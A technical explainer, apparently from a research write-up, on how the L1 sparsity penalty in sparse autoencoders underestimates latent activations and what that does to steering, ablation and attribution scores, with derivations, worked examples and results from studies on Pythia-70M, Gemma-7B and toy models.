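# How underestimated latent activations affect steering, ablation and circuit attribution

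## What latent activations are and why an L1 penalty lowers them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few learned directions, each multiplied by a number. Most of the interest has gone to the directions, because many of them correspond to something a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for bugs in computer code, both found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. But researchers also use the numbers to decide how strongly to steer a model along a direction, to estimate which concepts influenced an answer, and to choose which parts of a computation to include in a diagram. The original way of training an SAE makes these numbers too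 small.

### The activation vector and its decomposition

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector, x. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, x has 512 entries. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Others work on the output of a single component.

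The individual entries of x are rarely meaningful, since each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is that the model represents concepts as directions in the space of x, and fits in more directions than there are entries by making them almost perpendicular. This works because only a few concepts matter on any one token. "Feature" here means a concept as the model represents it. The units of the SAE are latents, and a latent may or may not match a feature. (Many papers use "feature" for both, which causes some confusion.)

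An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for each latent i:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i and b_i are learned weights and a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Each d_i is a decoder direction, the vector that latent i adds to the reconstruction. The error term ε = x − x̂ is the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so x = x̂ + ε holds exactly.

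The error term can be large. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with between 1 million and 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 are non-zero on an average token. These SAEs explain at least 65% of the variance in x, so the error accounts for up to 35%. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that the error accounts for 1–15% of the variance on Pythia-70M.

### The loss

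The standard training loss has two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, weighted by λ.

Researchers want to limit the number of active latents, but this count has no useful gradient because it stays the same under a small change to the weights. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, adds that minimising the count exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no one has an efficient general method. The classical substitute is the sum of the activations. This sum falls when a latent switches off, as intended, but it also falls when a latent stays on with a smaller activation.

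Unless the decoder directions have a fixed length, training could halve every activation and double every d_i, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The usual fix is to hold each d_i at length one, which *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) recommended for the same ambiguity in autoencoders trained on images. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiply each activation by the length of its direction, both in the penalty and in the activations they report, which has the same effect. Either way, a latent activation is a distance along d_i, in the units of x.

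### Shrinkage in one latent

Take the easiest possible case. The vector x contains a single feature of strength g, and the SAE has already found the right direction, so x = g d. What activation a should the latent have? The reconstruction is a d, and the loss is

(g − a)² + λa

Its derivative with respect to a is 2(a − g) + λ, which is zero at

a = g − λ/2

If g is below λ/2, this would be negative, and the best activation is zero. The SAE then misses the feature altogether.

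Setting a = g makes the reconstruction perfect but does not minimize the total loss. Lowering a from g by a small amount δ adds δ² to the squared error and subtracts λδ from the penalty, so the total loss falls whenever δ is less than λ. A smaller λ reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with λ = 1 and a true strength of 1, where the SAE learns an activation of 1/2.

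The amount lost, λ/2, does not depend on g, because the L1 penalty has the same slope for weak and strong activations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe a trial of a penalty that levels off for strong activations and so stops lowering them. The team shelved it because the resulting latents were much harder to interpret.

The size of the reduction also doesn't depend on how often the feature appears, at least in this simple case, because tokens without the feature add nothing to either term of the training loss. An encoder can make the reduction just by lowering the bias b_i by λ/2, which lowers every non-zero activation of that latent by the same amount.

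Because the decomposition x = x̂ + ε still holds, the missing λ/2 is now in the error term, as ε = (λ/2)d. This error points in the latent's own direction, which matters a good deal when someone intervenes on the latent.

The effect also occurs outside neural networks, in the lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trace it to Robert Tibshirani's 1996 lasso paper and credit Wright and Sharkey with pointing it out in SAEs.

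Wright and Sharkey use a slightly different loss, in which they divide the squared error by d, the number of entries in x, and write the penalty's coefficient as c. (This d is a plain number, not a direction.) Multiplying their whole loss by d changes nothing about where the minimum lies and gives back the earlier formula with λ = cd. The learned activation is therefore

a = g − cd/2

For their SAEs on Pythia-70M, c is 0.002 and d is 512, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.512 per activation. A constant loss is trivial for a strong activation and fatal for a weak one:

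| True strength g | Learned activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.488 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.488 | 26% |
| 5 | 4.488 | 10% |
| 20 | 19.488 | 3% |

Penalty coefficients from different papers are a poor guide to relative shrinkage until they are converted to the same units. With a coefficient of 0.002, dividing the squared error by d = 512 makes the bias 512 times larger than it would be without the division. Rescaling x matters just as much. Templeton and colleagues use a coefficient of 5 and leave the squared error undivided, but first scale x so that its average squared length equals its number of entries. The formula then predicts that each activation falls by 2.5. Anthropic has not published the size of the model, but in one with 4,096 entries a typical x would have length 64.

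The derivation assumes a single feature, the correct direction and training that has reached the minimum. Real SAEs have many latents active at once with overlapping directions, so each activation may not be lowered by exactly λ/2. Trained SAEs do still underestimate activations, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the bias grew as they raised λ.

### How researchers use the numbers

The simplest intervention is steering by addition. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) writes it as h′ = h + αd, where h is the activation vector and α is the steering coefficient. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The latent's activation is not in this formula, so it affects steering only if the researcher uses observed activations to choose α.

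Clamping sets the latent's activation to a chosen value while the model runs. That value is often a multiple of the latent's largest activation on some body of text. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, writes it as α times this maximum. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The SAE supplies both the maximum used to set the target value and the current activation that the target replaces.

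In zero ablation, the researcher clamps a latent to zero, runs the rest of the model and records how much the output changes. Each latent needs a separate run, which takes a lot of compute when hundreds are active on each token of a prompt.

An attribution score is a cheap estimate of the same effect. Let y be some output of interest, such as the model's preference for one next word over another. The score is

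f_i × (∇y · d_i)

where ∇y is the gradient of y with respect to x. The bracket measures how fast y changes as x moves along the decoder direction, and the activation says how far the latent has moved it. One backward pass through the model gives the score for every latent in the layer. It is only a straight-line approximation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating high scores as a shortlist to check by ablation or by patching, which means substituting values from another run.

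Researchers then assemble such scores into circuits, which are graphs of the latents that matter for some behaviour and the influences between them. Marks and colleagues score every latent and error term this way and keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. A related approach builds a replacement model, a copy of the original in which sparse latents replace some components, to trace how the latents interact. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) groups the graphs from both approaches as relying on first-order estimates.

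Finally, researchers use activations for ranking. They can sort texts by how strongly each one activates a given latent, then read the top of the list to work out what the latent responds to. They can also sort latents by how strongly each one activates on a given text. Templeton and colleagues did both. They displayed examples from the top 20 texts for a latent, and to find latents about a given concept, they examined the five with the highest activations on the last token of a prompt.

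### Keeping or dropping the error term

Any intervention that edits latents has to put a vector back into the model, and there are two ways to do it. Suppose the researcher changes latent i from f_i to a new value c. One option is to decode the edited latents and add the original error term back. The reconstruction cancels out, leaving

x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

so that nothing changes except along one direction. Templeton and colleagues do this, and *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes it as the convention in software libraries such as SAE-Lens.

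The other option is to pass on the edited reconstruction without ε. The model then continues from a vector that lacks everything the SAE missed, including the shortfall of every active latent, edited or not. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the error term as optional. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) calls substituting the reconstruction a common intervention, but avoids it by adding decoder directions directly to the model's activations. Two papers can therefore both report that they "clamped a latent" when their interventions were quite different.

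### SAEs without a penalty on magnitudes

Several newer sparse designs are "penalty-free" in the sense that no L1 penalty acts on the magnitudes they report, though two of the three below still have a sparsity penalty. The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest latents on each token, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone. In Bal's toy comparison, re-estimating the sizes of the active latents raised them by 22.5% in an L1 SAE and left those of a TopK SAE essentially unchanged. The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues uses one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their sizes, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get a similar separation from a single threshold. They point out that an ordinary ReLU encoder can silence a latent that responds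 weakly when its feature is absent only by lowering the bias, which also lowers the activation when the feature is present. Their JumpReLU encoder outputs zero below the threshold and the full value above it. Its penalty counts active latents regardless of size, so the encoder and decoder weights train purely for reconstruction. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses to test AI agents on interpretability research, consists of JumpReLU SAEs.

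## What the mathematics predicts for steering, ablation and attribution

An L1 penalty lowers the activation of an isolated latent by λ/2. On most tokens, though, dozens or hundreds of latents with overlapping directions are active at once, which changes how far each activation falls. The predictions for steering, ablation and attribution depend on the size of that drop, so we calculate it first.

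### Several active latents

Take the decoder directions as given and look for the activations that minimise the training loss on one token. Raising an active latent by a tiny amount δ lowers the squared error by 2δ(d_i · ε) and raises the penalty by λδ. At the minimum these two changes cancel, so

d_i · ε = λ/2

for every active latent i. The error term therefore has a projection of exactly λ/2 onto each active direction, whether the latent is strong or weak. For an inactive latent the projection is at most λ/2, since otherwise switching the latent on would lower the loss.

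Solving these equations together gives the activations. Let G be the matrix of inner products between the active directions, with ones on the diagonal and the cosine between each pair of directions everywhere else. Then

f = f_LS − (λ/2) G⁻¹1

Here 1 is a column of ones, and f_LS is the vector of least-squares activations, which would reconstruct x best with the same latents active and no penalty. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) gives this result for the lasso. Its loss has a factor of ½ in front of the squared error, so its λ corresponds to λ/2 here. Its coefficients can also be negative, which adds a sign to each entry of the column of ones. The inverse of G exists as long as no active direction is a linear combination of the others, which is normally true of a few hundred directions in a space of thousands of dimensions.

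A magnitude refit estimates f_LS in a trained SAE by keeping the same latents active and re-estimating their sizes without the penalty. The result matches the true strengths only if the directions are right and x contains nothing else that overlaps with them.

With two active latents whose directions have cosine ρ, each activation falls by

λ / (2(1 + ρ))

| Cosine ρ | Fall in each activation, in units of λ/2 |
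|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| close to 1 | 0.5 |

When the two directions have a positive dot product, the shortfall of one latent also adds to the projection onto the other, so a smaller shortfall in each is enough to reach λ/2. When the dot product is negative, the shortfalls partly cancel, so each has to be larger.

When many latents are active, even small overlaps between their directions can change the shrinkage in each activation by a factor of about two. If k latents are active and every pair has cosine ρ, each activation falls by λ/2 divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. For 50 latents, this is about half of λ/2 when ρ is 0.02 and nearly double λ/2 when ρ is −0.01.

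The penalty can raise an activation. Suppose that latent 1 has cosine 0.6 with latents 2 and 3, which are perpendicular to each other. Under the formula, the penalty lowers the activations of latents 2 and 3 by 1.43 times λ/2 each and raises that of latent 1 by 0.71 times λ/2. One unit of latent 1 adds the same penalty as one unit of latent 2 or 3 but helps reconstruct the input along both of their directions, so the optimal code uses more of it. The penalty always lowers the sum of the activations relative to least squares, but it doesn't necessarily lower each one.

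### How close a trained encoder comes

All this describes the best possible activations, which an SAE doesn't compute. Its encoder applies the same weights and biases to every token. The ideal reduction depends on which other latents are active, so a fixed rule can only get it right on average.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version of this. If there are more features than entries in x, and two or more features can be present at once, an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity cannot recover the right code for every input. Its outputs before the nonlinearity are linear functions of x, so they vary in no more dimensions than x has. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the optimal one. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026)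 likewise describes an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding that is exact only when the encoder is sufficiently expressive and well trained.

In Bal's toy comparison, refitting the activation magnitudes of a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, removed 64.8% of its squared reconstruction error but left its average activation unchanged. Some activations had been too high and others too low, and these errors averaged out. A refit that improves reconstruction is therefore evidence of shrinkage only if it also raises the activations.

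The optimal code may also not be the right target. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call SAE encoders a weak algorithm for sparse approximation, but they relay the argument that a model probably can't use a feature that takes an iterative search to find, so a simple encoder may stay closer to the features the model can use. They consider this an open question.

The SAE published by Templeton and colleagues allows a rough check on the size of the effect. In its units, λ/2 is 2.5. If 300 latents were active with perpendicular directions, the missing pieces would have a squared length of 300 × 2.5², or 1,875. If x had 4,096 entries, its average squared length would be 4,096, and the missing pieces would make up 46% of that. But the whole error term accounts for at most 35% of the variance in x. So either the model is wider than that, or well under 300 latents are active, or the typical reduction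 is smaller than λ/2. The worked examples below use λ/2 for isolated latents, which is reasonable for the direction of the bias but only a guide to its size.

### Steering

Shrinkage has no effect on steering by addition when α is a plain number such as 20. The L1 penalty may still have led training to a worse direction d_i, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, but rescaling the activations doesn't fix that.

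Shrinkage comes in when researchers express the coefficient in units of observed activation. Suppose that the true strength of a feature peaks at g, so that the SAE reports a peak of g − λ/2. To add the true peak on a token where the feature is absent, a researcher has to multiply the reported peak by

g / (g − λ/2)

Anyone who knows λ can calculate the factor from the reported peak a as 1 + λ/(2a). For Pythia-70M, where λ/2 = 0.512, the factor is 1.03 for a true peak of 20, 1.34 for a true peak of 2 and 2.05 for a true peak of 1.

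Shrinkage alone would have to remove 90% of the peak activation to explain a tenfold multiplier, and 80% to explain a fivefold one. These are very large losses for a peak, since a constant reduction removes a smaller fraction of a strong activation than of a weak one.

Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum. For shrinkage alone to explain that multiplier, it would have to remove 90% of the latent's peak activation. With λ/2 = 2.5, the true peak would then be 2.78 and the reported peak 0.28. Yet when the researchers ran the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article through the model in several languages, this latent had the highest average activation of any latent in every language. That would be very odd for a latent that never exceeds 0.28, in an activation vector whose length is in the tens. Shrinkage might explain a small part of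 the multiplier, but something else has to explain most of it.

When a latent is clamped to its reported peak, the error term can make up the shortfall from the true peak. Let λ/2 = 1 and the true peak be 10, so that the reported peak is 9, and suppose a researcher clamps the latent to 9. On a token where the feature is absent, the model receives a strength of 9, one short of the true peak. On a token where the feature is present, the error term contains another 1 along the same direction, so the total is 10 if the researcher keeps the error term and 9 if they drop it. The inflation formula therefore applies when the feature is absent or the error term is dropped. Templeton and colleagues kept the error term, but the formula applies to their experiments because they steered in contexts where the latent was inactive.

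### Ablation

Setting an isolated latent to zero, with the error term kept, changes the vector from x to x − f_i d_i. This removes g − λ/2 of the feature's strength g and leaves λ/2 behind. If the output depends linearly on the feature, the measured effect is too small by a fraction λ/(2g). With λ/2 = 1, ablating a feature of strength 10 gives 90% of the true effect, and ablating one of strength 2 gives half.

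When directions overlap, the amount of d_i left behind is entry i of (λ/2)G⁻¹1, which may be more or less than λ/2. The projection of the whole error term onto d_i is still exactly λ/2, because the other latents' shortfalls, projected onto d_i, account for the difference.

Dropping the error term gets rid of the remainder, but whether it also corrects the measured effect depends on the baseline:

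| Ablated run | Baseline | What separates the two runs | Left of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error term kept | Original model | (g − λ/2) d_i | (λ/2) d_i |
| Error term dropped | Unedited reconstruction | (g − λ/2) d_i | Nothing |
| Error term dropped | Original model | (g − λ/2) d_i + ε | Nothing |

In the second row, none of the feature remains in the ablated run, but the baseline was already short by λ/2, so the difference is no larger than in the first row. In the third row, the difference includes the full strength g, the shortfall of every other active latent, and everything else the SAE failed to reconstruct. The second comparison can therefore underestimate the effect and the third can overestimate it badly, even though both use the same ablated vector.

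In the extreme case, a feature is weaker than λ/2 and its latent has an activation of zero. Ablating the latent then changes nothing even though the feature is present, but steering along the direction would still work. Bal found this combination in a toy model, but with TopK SAEs, where an L1 penalty can't be the cause. The model stored some pairs of features as opposite ends of one direction, and the latent fired for only one feature of each pair. Ablating the latent had no effect on the other feature, but steering through it with the sign reversed moved that feature 143 to 310 times as much as the remaining features on average. Finding no ablation effect but a strong steering effect is therefore poor evidence of shrinkage unless the SAE had an L1 penalty and a refit would turn the latent on.

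The linear assumption is doubtful for small changes. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) moved the activations of GPT-2, a small language model, along the directions of SAE errors and measured how far its predictions shifted. The curves typically started with a plateau, where the predictions hardly changed, and then rose roughly in a straight line. If ablation removes only half of a weak feature, the change may stay within the plateau, and the measured effect would be close to zero instead of half the true effect. The curves start from the model's original activations, so they are weaker evidence on whether the λ/2 left after ablating a strong latent matters.

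Replacing a latent's value with its value from another prompt, instead of with zero, can cancel the bias. Marks and colleagues use pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and compare the model's preference for "is" or "are". A latent for schools would be active on both prompts and underestimated by λ/2 on each, so the difference between its two values is correct. A latent for plural nouns would be active only on "The teachers", so the difference is too small by λ/2. The bias remains only for latents that are active on one prompt but not the other, and these will include many of the latents that explain a change in behaviour.

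Replacing a latent's activation with its average over a dataset produces an intermediate bias. If the latent is active on a fraction p of tokens, the average is underestimated by pλ/2, so the difference between an active value and the average is too small by (1 − p)λ/2. This bias almost vanishes for a latent that is nearly always active, but is practically as large as in zero ablation for one that is active on 1% of tokens.

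### Attribution

An attribution score is a latent's activation times its gradient. If the researcher keeps the error term, the model still runs on its original vector x, so the gradient is correct. The activation is too low by λ/2, so each score is off by λ/2 times the gradient.

That is enough to change a ranking. Let λ/2 = 1 and take two latents with perpendicular directions:

| | True activation | Gradient | True score | Measured activation | Measured score |
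|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Latent B | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1 | 6 |
| Error term | | | 0 | | 7 |

Underestimating both activations by one unit raises A's share of the two latents' combined score from 45% to 60%, so A scores higher than B even though B truly contributes more. The ranking reverses because one unit of B's activation contributes six times as much to the output as one unit of A's.

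Two latents with positive scores swap order when the one with the higher true score also has the larger gradient and the gap between their true scores is smaller than λ/2 times the gap between their gradients. In this example, the scores differ by 2 and the gradients by 5. Weakly active but very influential latents are most at risk, and a circuit that keeps only nodes above a threshold may omit them. With a threshold of 8, both latents belong in the graph but only A is included.

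The missing 7 goes to the error term. This term consists of one unit along each direction, so its score is 1 + 6 = 7, and the total is still 22. In a circuit graph with error nodes, shrinkage therefore moves credit from latents to the error node, which in this example ends up with more credit than B.

However, a large error node is weak evidence of shrinkage. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied errors in two penalty-free designs, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. They could predict about half of the error vector with a linear function of x, and checked that this function was not mostly reversing shrinkage. So much of the error can be linearly predictable for other reasons, such as features the SAE has not learned.

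Curvature is another cause of low scores. Marks and colleagues compared first-order scores with the effects of real interventions and found good agreement, except in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where the scores were too low. The straight-line approximation probably causes this discrepancy. Shrinkage can't explain it, since the scores and the interventions use the same activations. Marks and colleagues switched to integrated gradients, which average the gradient at ten points between the starting value and the replacement value. This improves the approximation but doesn't reduce the bias from shrinkage, because the path still ends at x − f_i d_i, where part of the feature remains.

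### What a constant loss leaves intact

If a latent loses the same amount on every token, the order of its examples and the differences between their activations stay the same, but the ratios change. With λ/2 = 1, strengths of 10 and 5 become 9 and 4, so the stronger example looks 2.25 times as strong instead of twice as strong. Examples with true strengths below λ/2 all become zero and tie. Any fixed threshold also becomes stricter, so a threshold of 3 on the reported activation admits only examples with a true strength above 4.

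Subtracting an equal amount from different latents on one token likewise preserves their order. When the latents' directions are perpendicular, the basic formula therefore gives no reason to worry about ranking latents by magnitude, which Bal lists among the uses that shrinkage puts at risk. The risk comes from unequal losses, and an average rise of 22.5% after a refit doesn't show whether the losses were equal.

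The same latent can lose different amounts of activation on different tokens, partly because it overlaps with other active latents. Suppose a latent has strength 5 on a token where it is active alone, and strength 4.8 on another where a second latent with cosine 0.5 is also active. With λ/2 = 1, the optimal activations are 4 and 4.13, so the token with the lower strength gets the higher activation. Such reversals affect only examples whose strengths were already close. A trained encoder can't adjust to each combination of active latents as the optimum does, so it may preserve the order better, or disturb it through encoding errors.

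### When normalisation cancels the bias

Language models usually rescale the residual stream before passing it to each component. The two common methods, layer normalisation and RMS normalisation, divide the vector by a measure of its size, and layer normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries. If the whole vector shrinks by 10%, so does the divisor, and the component receives the same input as before. This does not guarantee that shrinkage is harmless when only part of the vector shrinks.

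The argument does not apply to an intervention that keeps the error term. The reconstruction and the error term add up to the original x, so the vector is not too short. The argument matters when the reconstruction replaces x, but even then it holds only in special cases.

The first requirement for normalisation to undo the shrinkage is that every component of the vector shrinks by the same percentage, which doesn't happen when a constant is subtracted from each. Suppose x has components of 10 and 2 along two perpendicular directions. Dividing by the vector's length gives 0.981 and 0.196. A uniform 10% reduction gives 9 and 1.8, which normalise to the same values. Subtracting 1 from each component gives 9 and 1, which normalise to 0.994 and 0.110, so the strong component is slightly too large and the weak one is 44% too small. The penalty doesn't apply to the decoder's bias vector b, which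 makes the shrinkage more uneven.

The effect of shrinkage also depends on the SAE's position. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and these additions are not normalised. Suppose an SAE on the residual stream returns 0.9x instead of x. The next component normalises its input, so it still produces the right output o, but the stream now holds 0.9x + o instead of x + o. After the next normalisation, this is equivalent to x + 1.11o, which gives the newer output too much weight. Normalisation cancels the shrinkage completely only if nothing more is added before the final normalisation. It corrects even less when the SAE is on the output of a single component, because the shrunken output joins a stream that is otherwise at full size.

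The usual measure of shrinkage captures only the uniform part. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias, γ, so that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the smallest squared error. A value of 1 means no bias and lower values mean shrinkage. The optimality conditions show where it comes from. *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) derives an identity which, in the notation here and leaving b aside, is

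x̂ · ε = (λ/2)(f_1 + f_2 + …)

The error term therefore points partly along the reconstruction. On a single token this gives

γ = ‖x̂‖² / (‖x̂‖² + (λ/2)(f_1 + f_2 + …))

which is below 1 whenever any latent is active. (The published measure averages the top and bottom over many tokens.)

In the example with components 10 and 2, γ is 82/92, or 0.89. Dividing the reconstruction by γ gives 10.1 and 1.12, which is about right for the strong latent but still 44% too low for the weak one. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a γ of about 0.98 for SAEs trained on a model that plays chess and about 0.80 for an Othello model. Because strong latents dominate γ, even the chess value is compatible with large losses in weak ones.

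Comparing the length of the reconstruction with that of x is even less reliable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that an unbiased SAE produces reconstructions shorter than its inputs if it misses part of them. Even without shrinkage, an SAE that leaves 35% of the squared length unexplained would return vectors at about 81% of full length.

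## Experiments that correct the magnitudes and rerun the model

The cleanest way to study shrinkage is to correct a trained SAE's activations, leave everything else alone and see what changes. Only a handful of experiments come close to this. They measure how well the corrected SAE reconstructs x, or how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces x. None repeats a steering or ablation experiment with corrected magnitudes, so they are better evidence of the size of the bias than of its consequences.

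### Rescaling the latents of Pythia-70M

Wright and Sharkey trained an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers. In the first five layers, the reconstructions averaged 84–89% of the length of x. They then inserted a scaling factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, switched off the L1 penalty and trained further. In the most restricted version, they trained only the scaling factors, so the same latents stayed active and kept their directions. In another, they also trained the decoder directions and decoder bias. They tried retraining the encoder too, but many more latents became active without the L1 penalty, so they set those versions aside.

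To test whether this helped, they ran the model on the reconstruction, without the error term, and calculated its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. The scaling factors alone closed 16% of the perplexity gap between the original model and the model running on the reconstruction, and cut the squared error by 6%. Retraining the decoder as well closed 24% of the gap and cut the error by 9%. Training the original SAE for longer closed 0.5% of the gap, so extra training doesn't explain the gains.

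These are the results by layer for the version with a retrained decoder:

| Layer | Active latents per token | Length relative to x, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 → 0.98 | 93.8 → 78.8 | 28% |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 → 0.95 | 76.2 → 69.5 | 18% |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 → 0.93 | 85.3 → 75.2 | 22% |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 → 0.92 | 85.1 → 75.7 | 21% |
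| 5 | 50 | 0.87 → 0.93 | 67.6 → 61.8 | 21% |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 73.2 → 61.3 | 35% |

The last column is based on an assumed perplexity of 39.6 for the original model, which makes the six shares average 24.1%, as Wright and Sharkey report. The sixth layer gained the most even though its reconstructions were already at full length. Either most of that gain came from the retrained directions, or the weaker latents had lost magnitude even though the reconstructions as a whole had not.

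About three quarters of the damage remains after the correction. Shrinkage may still cause more than a quarter of it, because the correction multiplies all of a latent's activations by the same factor. Suppose that λ/2 is 1 and a latent's true strength is 3 on some tokens and 10 on equally many others, so that the SAE outputs 2 and 9. The best single factor is 1.13, which gives 2.26 and 10.16. The strong activation is now slightly too high and the weak one is still 25% too low. The 16% is therefore closer to a minimum for what correct magnitudes would achieve in these SAEs.

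The squared error in layer 5 is also high enough to allow a larger effect. The basic formula predicts a loss of 0.512 on each of the 50 or so active latents. If their directions were perpendicular, restoring the lost magnitude would remove about 13 of the total squared error of 33, but the retrained decoder removed only 3. The scaling factors may be too crude to recover the rest, or the directions may overlap, which would leave less to recover. An average cosine of 0.06 between them would be enough to explain the difference.

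Wright and Sharkey also found that weaker latents in layer 5 tended to need proportionally more correction. The scaling factors had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of a latent's average strength. This fits the formula, since a constant loss is a larger share of a weak activation. The absolute increase in each latent's average activation had almost no correlation with strength (−0.08), which also fits.

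In the simple case, how often a latent is active should make no difference, but the scaling factors had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of frequency. Even the absolute increases correlated with it at 0.57. Overall, frequent but weakly active latents received the largest scaling factors.

Part of the explanation may be that a rare latent is more likely to fire by accident, through interference from similar directions. Its activation should be zero on those tokens, so a factor fitted to all tokens comes out too low, and the latent looks less suppressed than it is. Wright and Sharkey discuss this kind of noise but did not expect it to link frequency to the correction. Whatever the cause, if frequent latents lose more than rare ones, subtracting a constant from every latent describes a trained SAE poorly, and comparisons between latents are less reliable than the simple formula implies.

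### Refitting each token separately

Gao and colleagues refit the magnitudes separately for each token, with the decoder frozen, so they did not have to compromise on a single factor. Statisticians have long done something similar after running a lasso. The refit raised activations on average in L1-trained SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, where the changes were also smaller. It reduced the squared error and improved the model's next-token predictions in both designs, but the L1-trained SAEs still performed worse than the TopK ones.

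Since the TopK SAEs improved too, part of the improvement in an L1-trained SAE would probably have happened without shrinkage.

Bal repeated the test on a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions, using one SAE of each kind with about four active latents per token:

| | Change in average activation | Squared error removed |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK SAE | −0.05% | 64.8% |

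The first column is good evidence of shrinkage, but the second is much harder to interpret because a large improvement is almost guaranteed. Adjusting four magnitudes in an 8-dimensional space can remove about half of even a random error. In layer 5 of Pythia-70M, by contrast, adjusting 50 magnitudes in 512 dimensions could remove only about 10% of a random error.

The toy model and the language models disagree on which SAE has the lower error after the refit. Before the refit, Bal's L1 SAEs had an average squared error of 0.0143 and the TopK SAEs 0.0106. If the percentages in the table apply to these averages, the refit reduces them to about 0.0013 and 0.0037, which gives the L1 SAEs the lower error. In language models, Gao and colleagues found that the refit closed only part of the gap between the two types. My guess is that dictionary size explains the difference. Bal's SAEs have 128 latents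 for 32 features, so they can get little wrong except magnitudes, whereas an SAE on a language model also lacks many features.

A rise of 22.5% implies a modest correction for steering. To add a feature at its true strength, a researcher would have to multiply the reported activation by 1.225. The factor would usually be smaller for a latent's peak activation.

### Removing shrinkage without changing the directions

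Wright and Sharkey's length ratios overstate shrinkage, because even an unbiased SAE returns short vectors. When the bias measure γ of Rajamanoharan and colleagues is 1, the error term is perpendicular to the reconstruction on average, since otherwise a longer or shorter reconstruction would remove some of it. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

average ‖x‖² = average ‖x̂‖² + average ‖ε‖²

so any error at all makes the reconstruction shorter than x on average.

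This helps explain why Wright and Sharkey's corrected reconstructions in layers 2 to 5 were still only 92–95% as long as x. The retrained decoder closed 45–80% of the original shortfall in the first five layers. Much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from things the SAE never learned to represent.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues report γ for many L1-trained SAEs on Gemma-7B, an open model from Google. These are some of the results for the residual stream at layer 20:

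| λ (in their units) | Active latents per token | Share of latents that ever fire | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 10.4 | 92.5% | 0.773 |
| 0.00010 | 13.8 | 97.5% | 0.797 |
| 0.00007 | 21.3 | 99.6% | 0.824 |
| 0.00004 | 46.4 | 99.9% | 0.874 |
| 0.000015 | 50.3 | 9.5% | 2.179 |

In the first four rows, a stronger penalty goes with a lower γ, as the theory predicts. The best uniform correction, 1/γ, ranges from 1.14 to 1.29 in these rows, so Bal's factor of 1.2 isn't limited to toy models. The last row's γ is above 1, which is impossible for an SAE with optimal activations. More than 90% of that SAE's latents never fired, so its γ reflects failed training and isn't a useful measure of shrinkage.

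Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1, both on a small one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B. They also reconstructed x better than L1-trained SAEs. To test whether correct magnitudes were the reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues took L1-trained SAEs on the one-layer model, froze the encoder and decoder directions, and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. The shift can undo a constant reduction in a latent's activation, which scaling alone cannot. The corrected SAEs have the same architecture as a Gated SAE, so any remaining difference must come from the directions learned in training.

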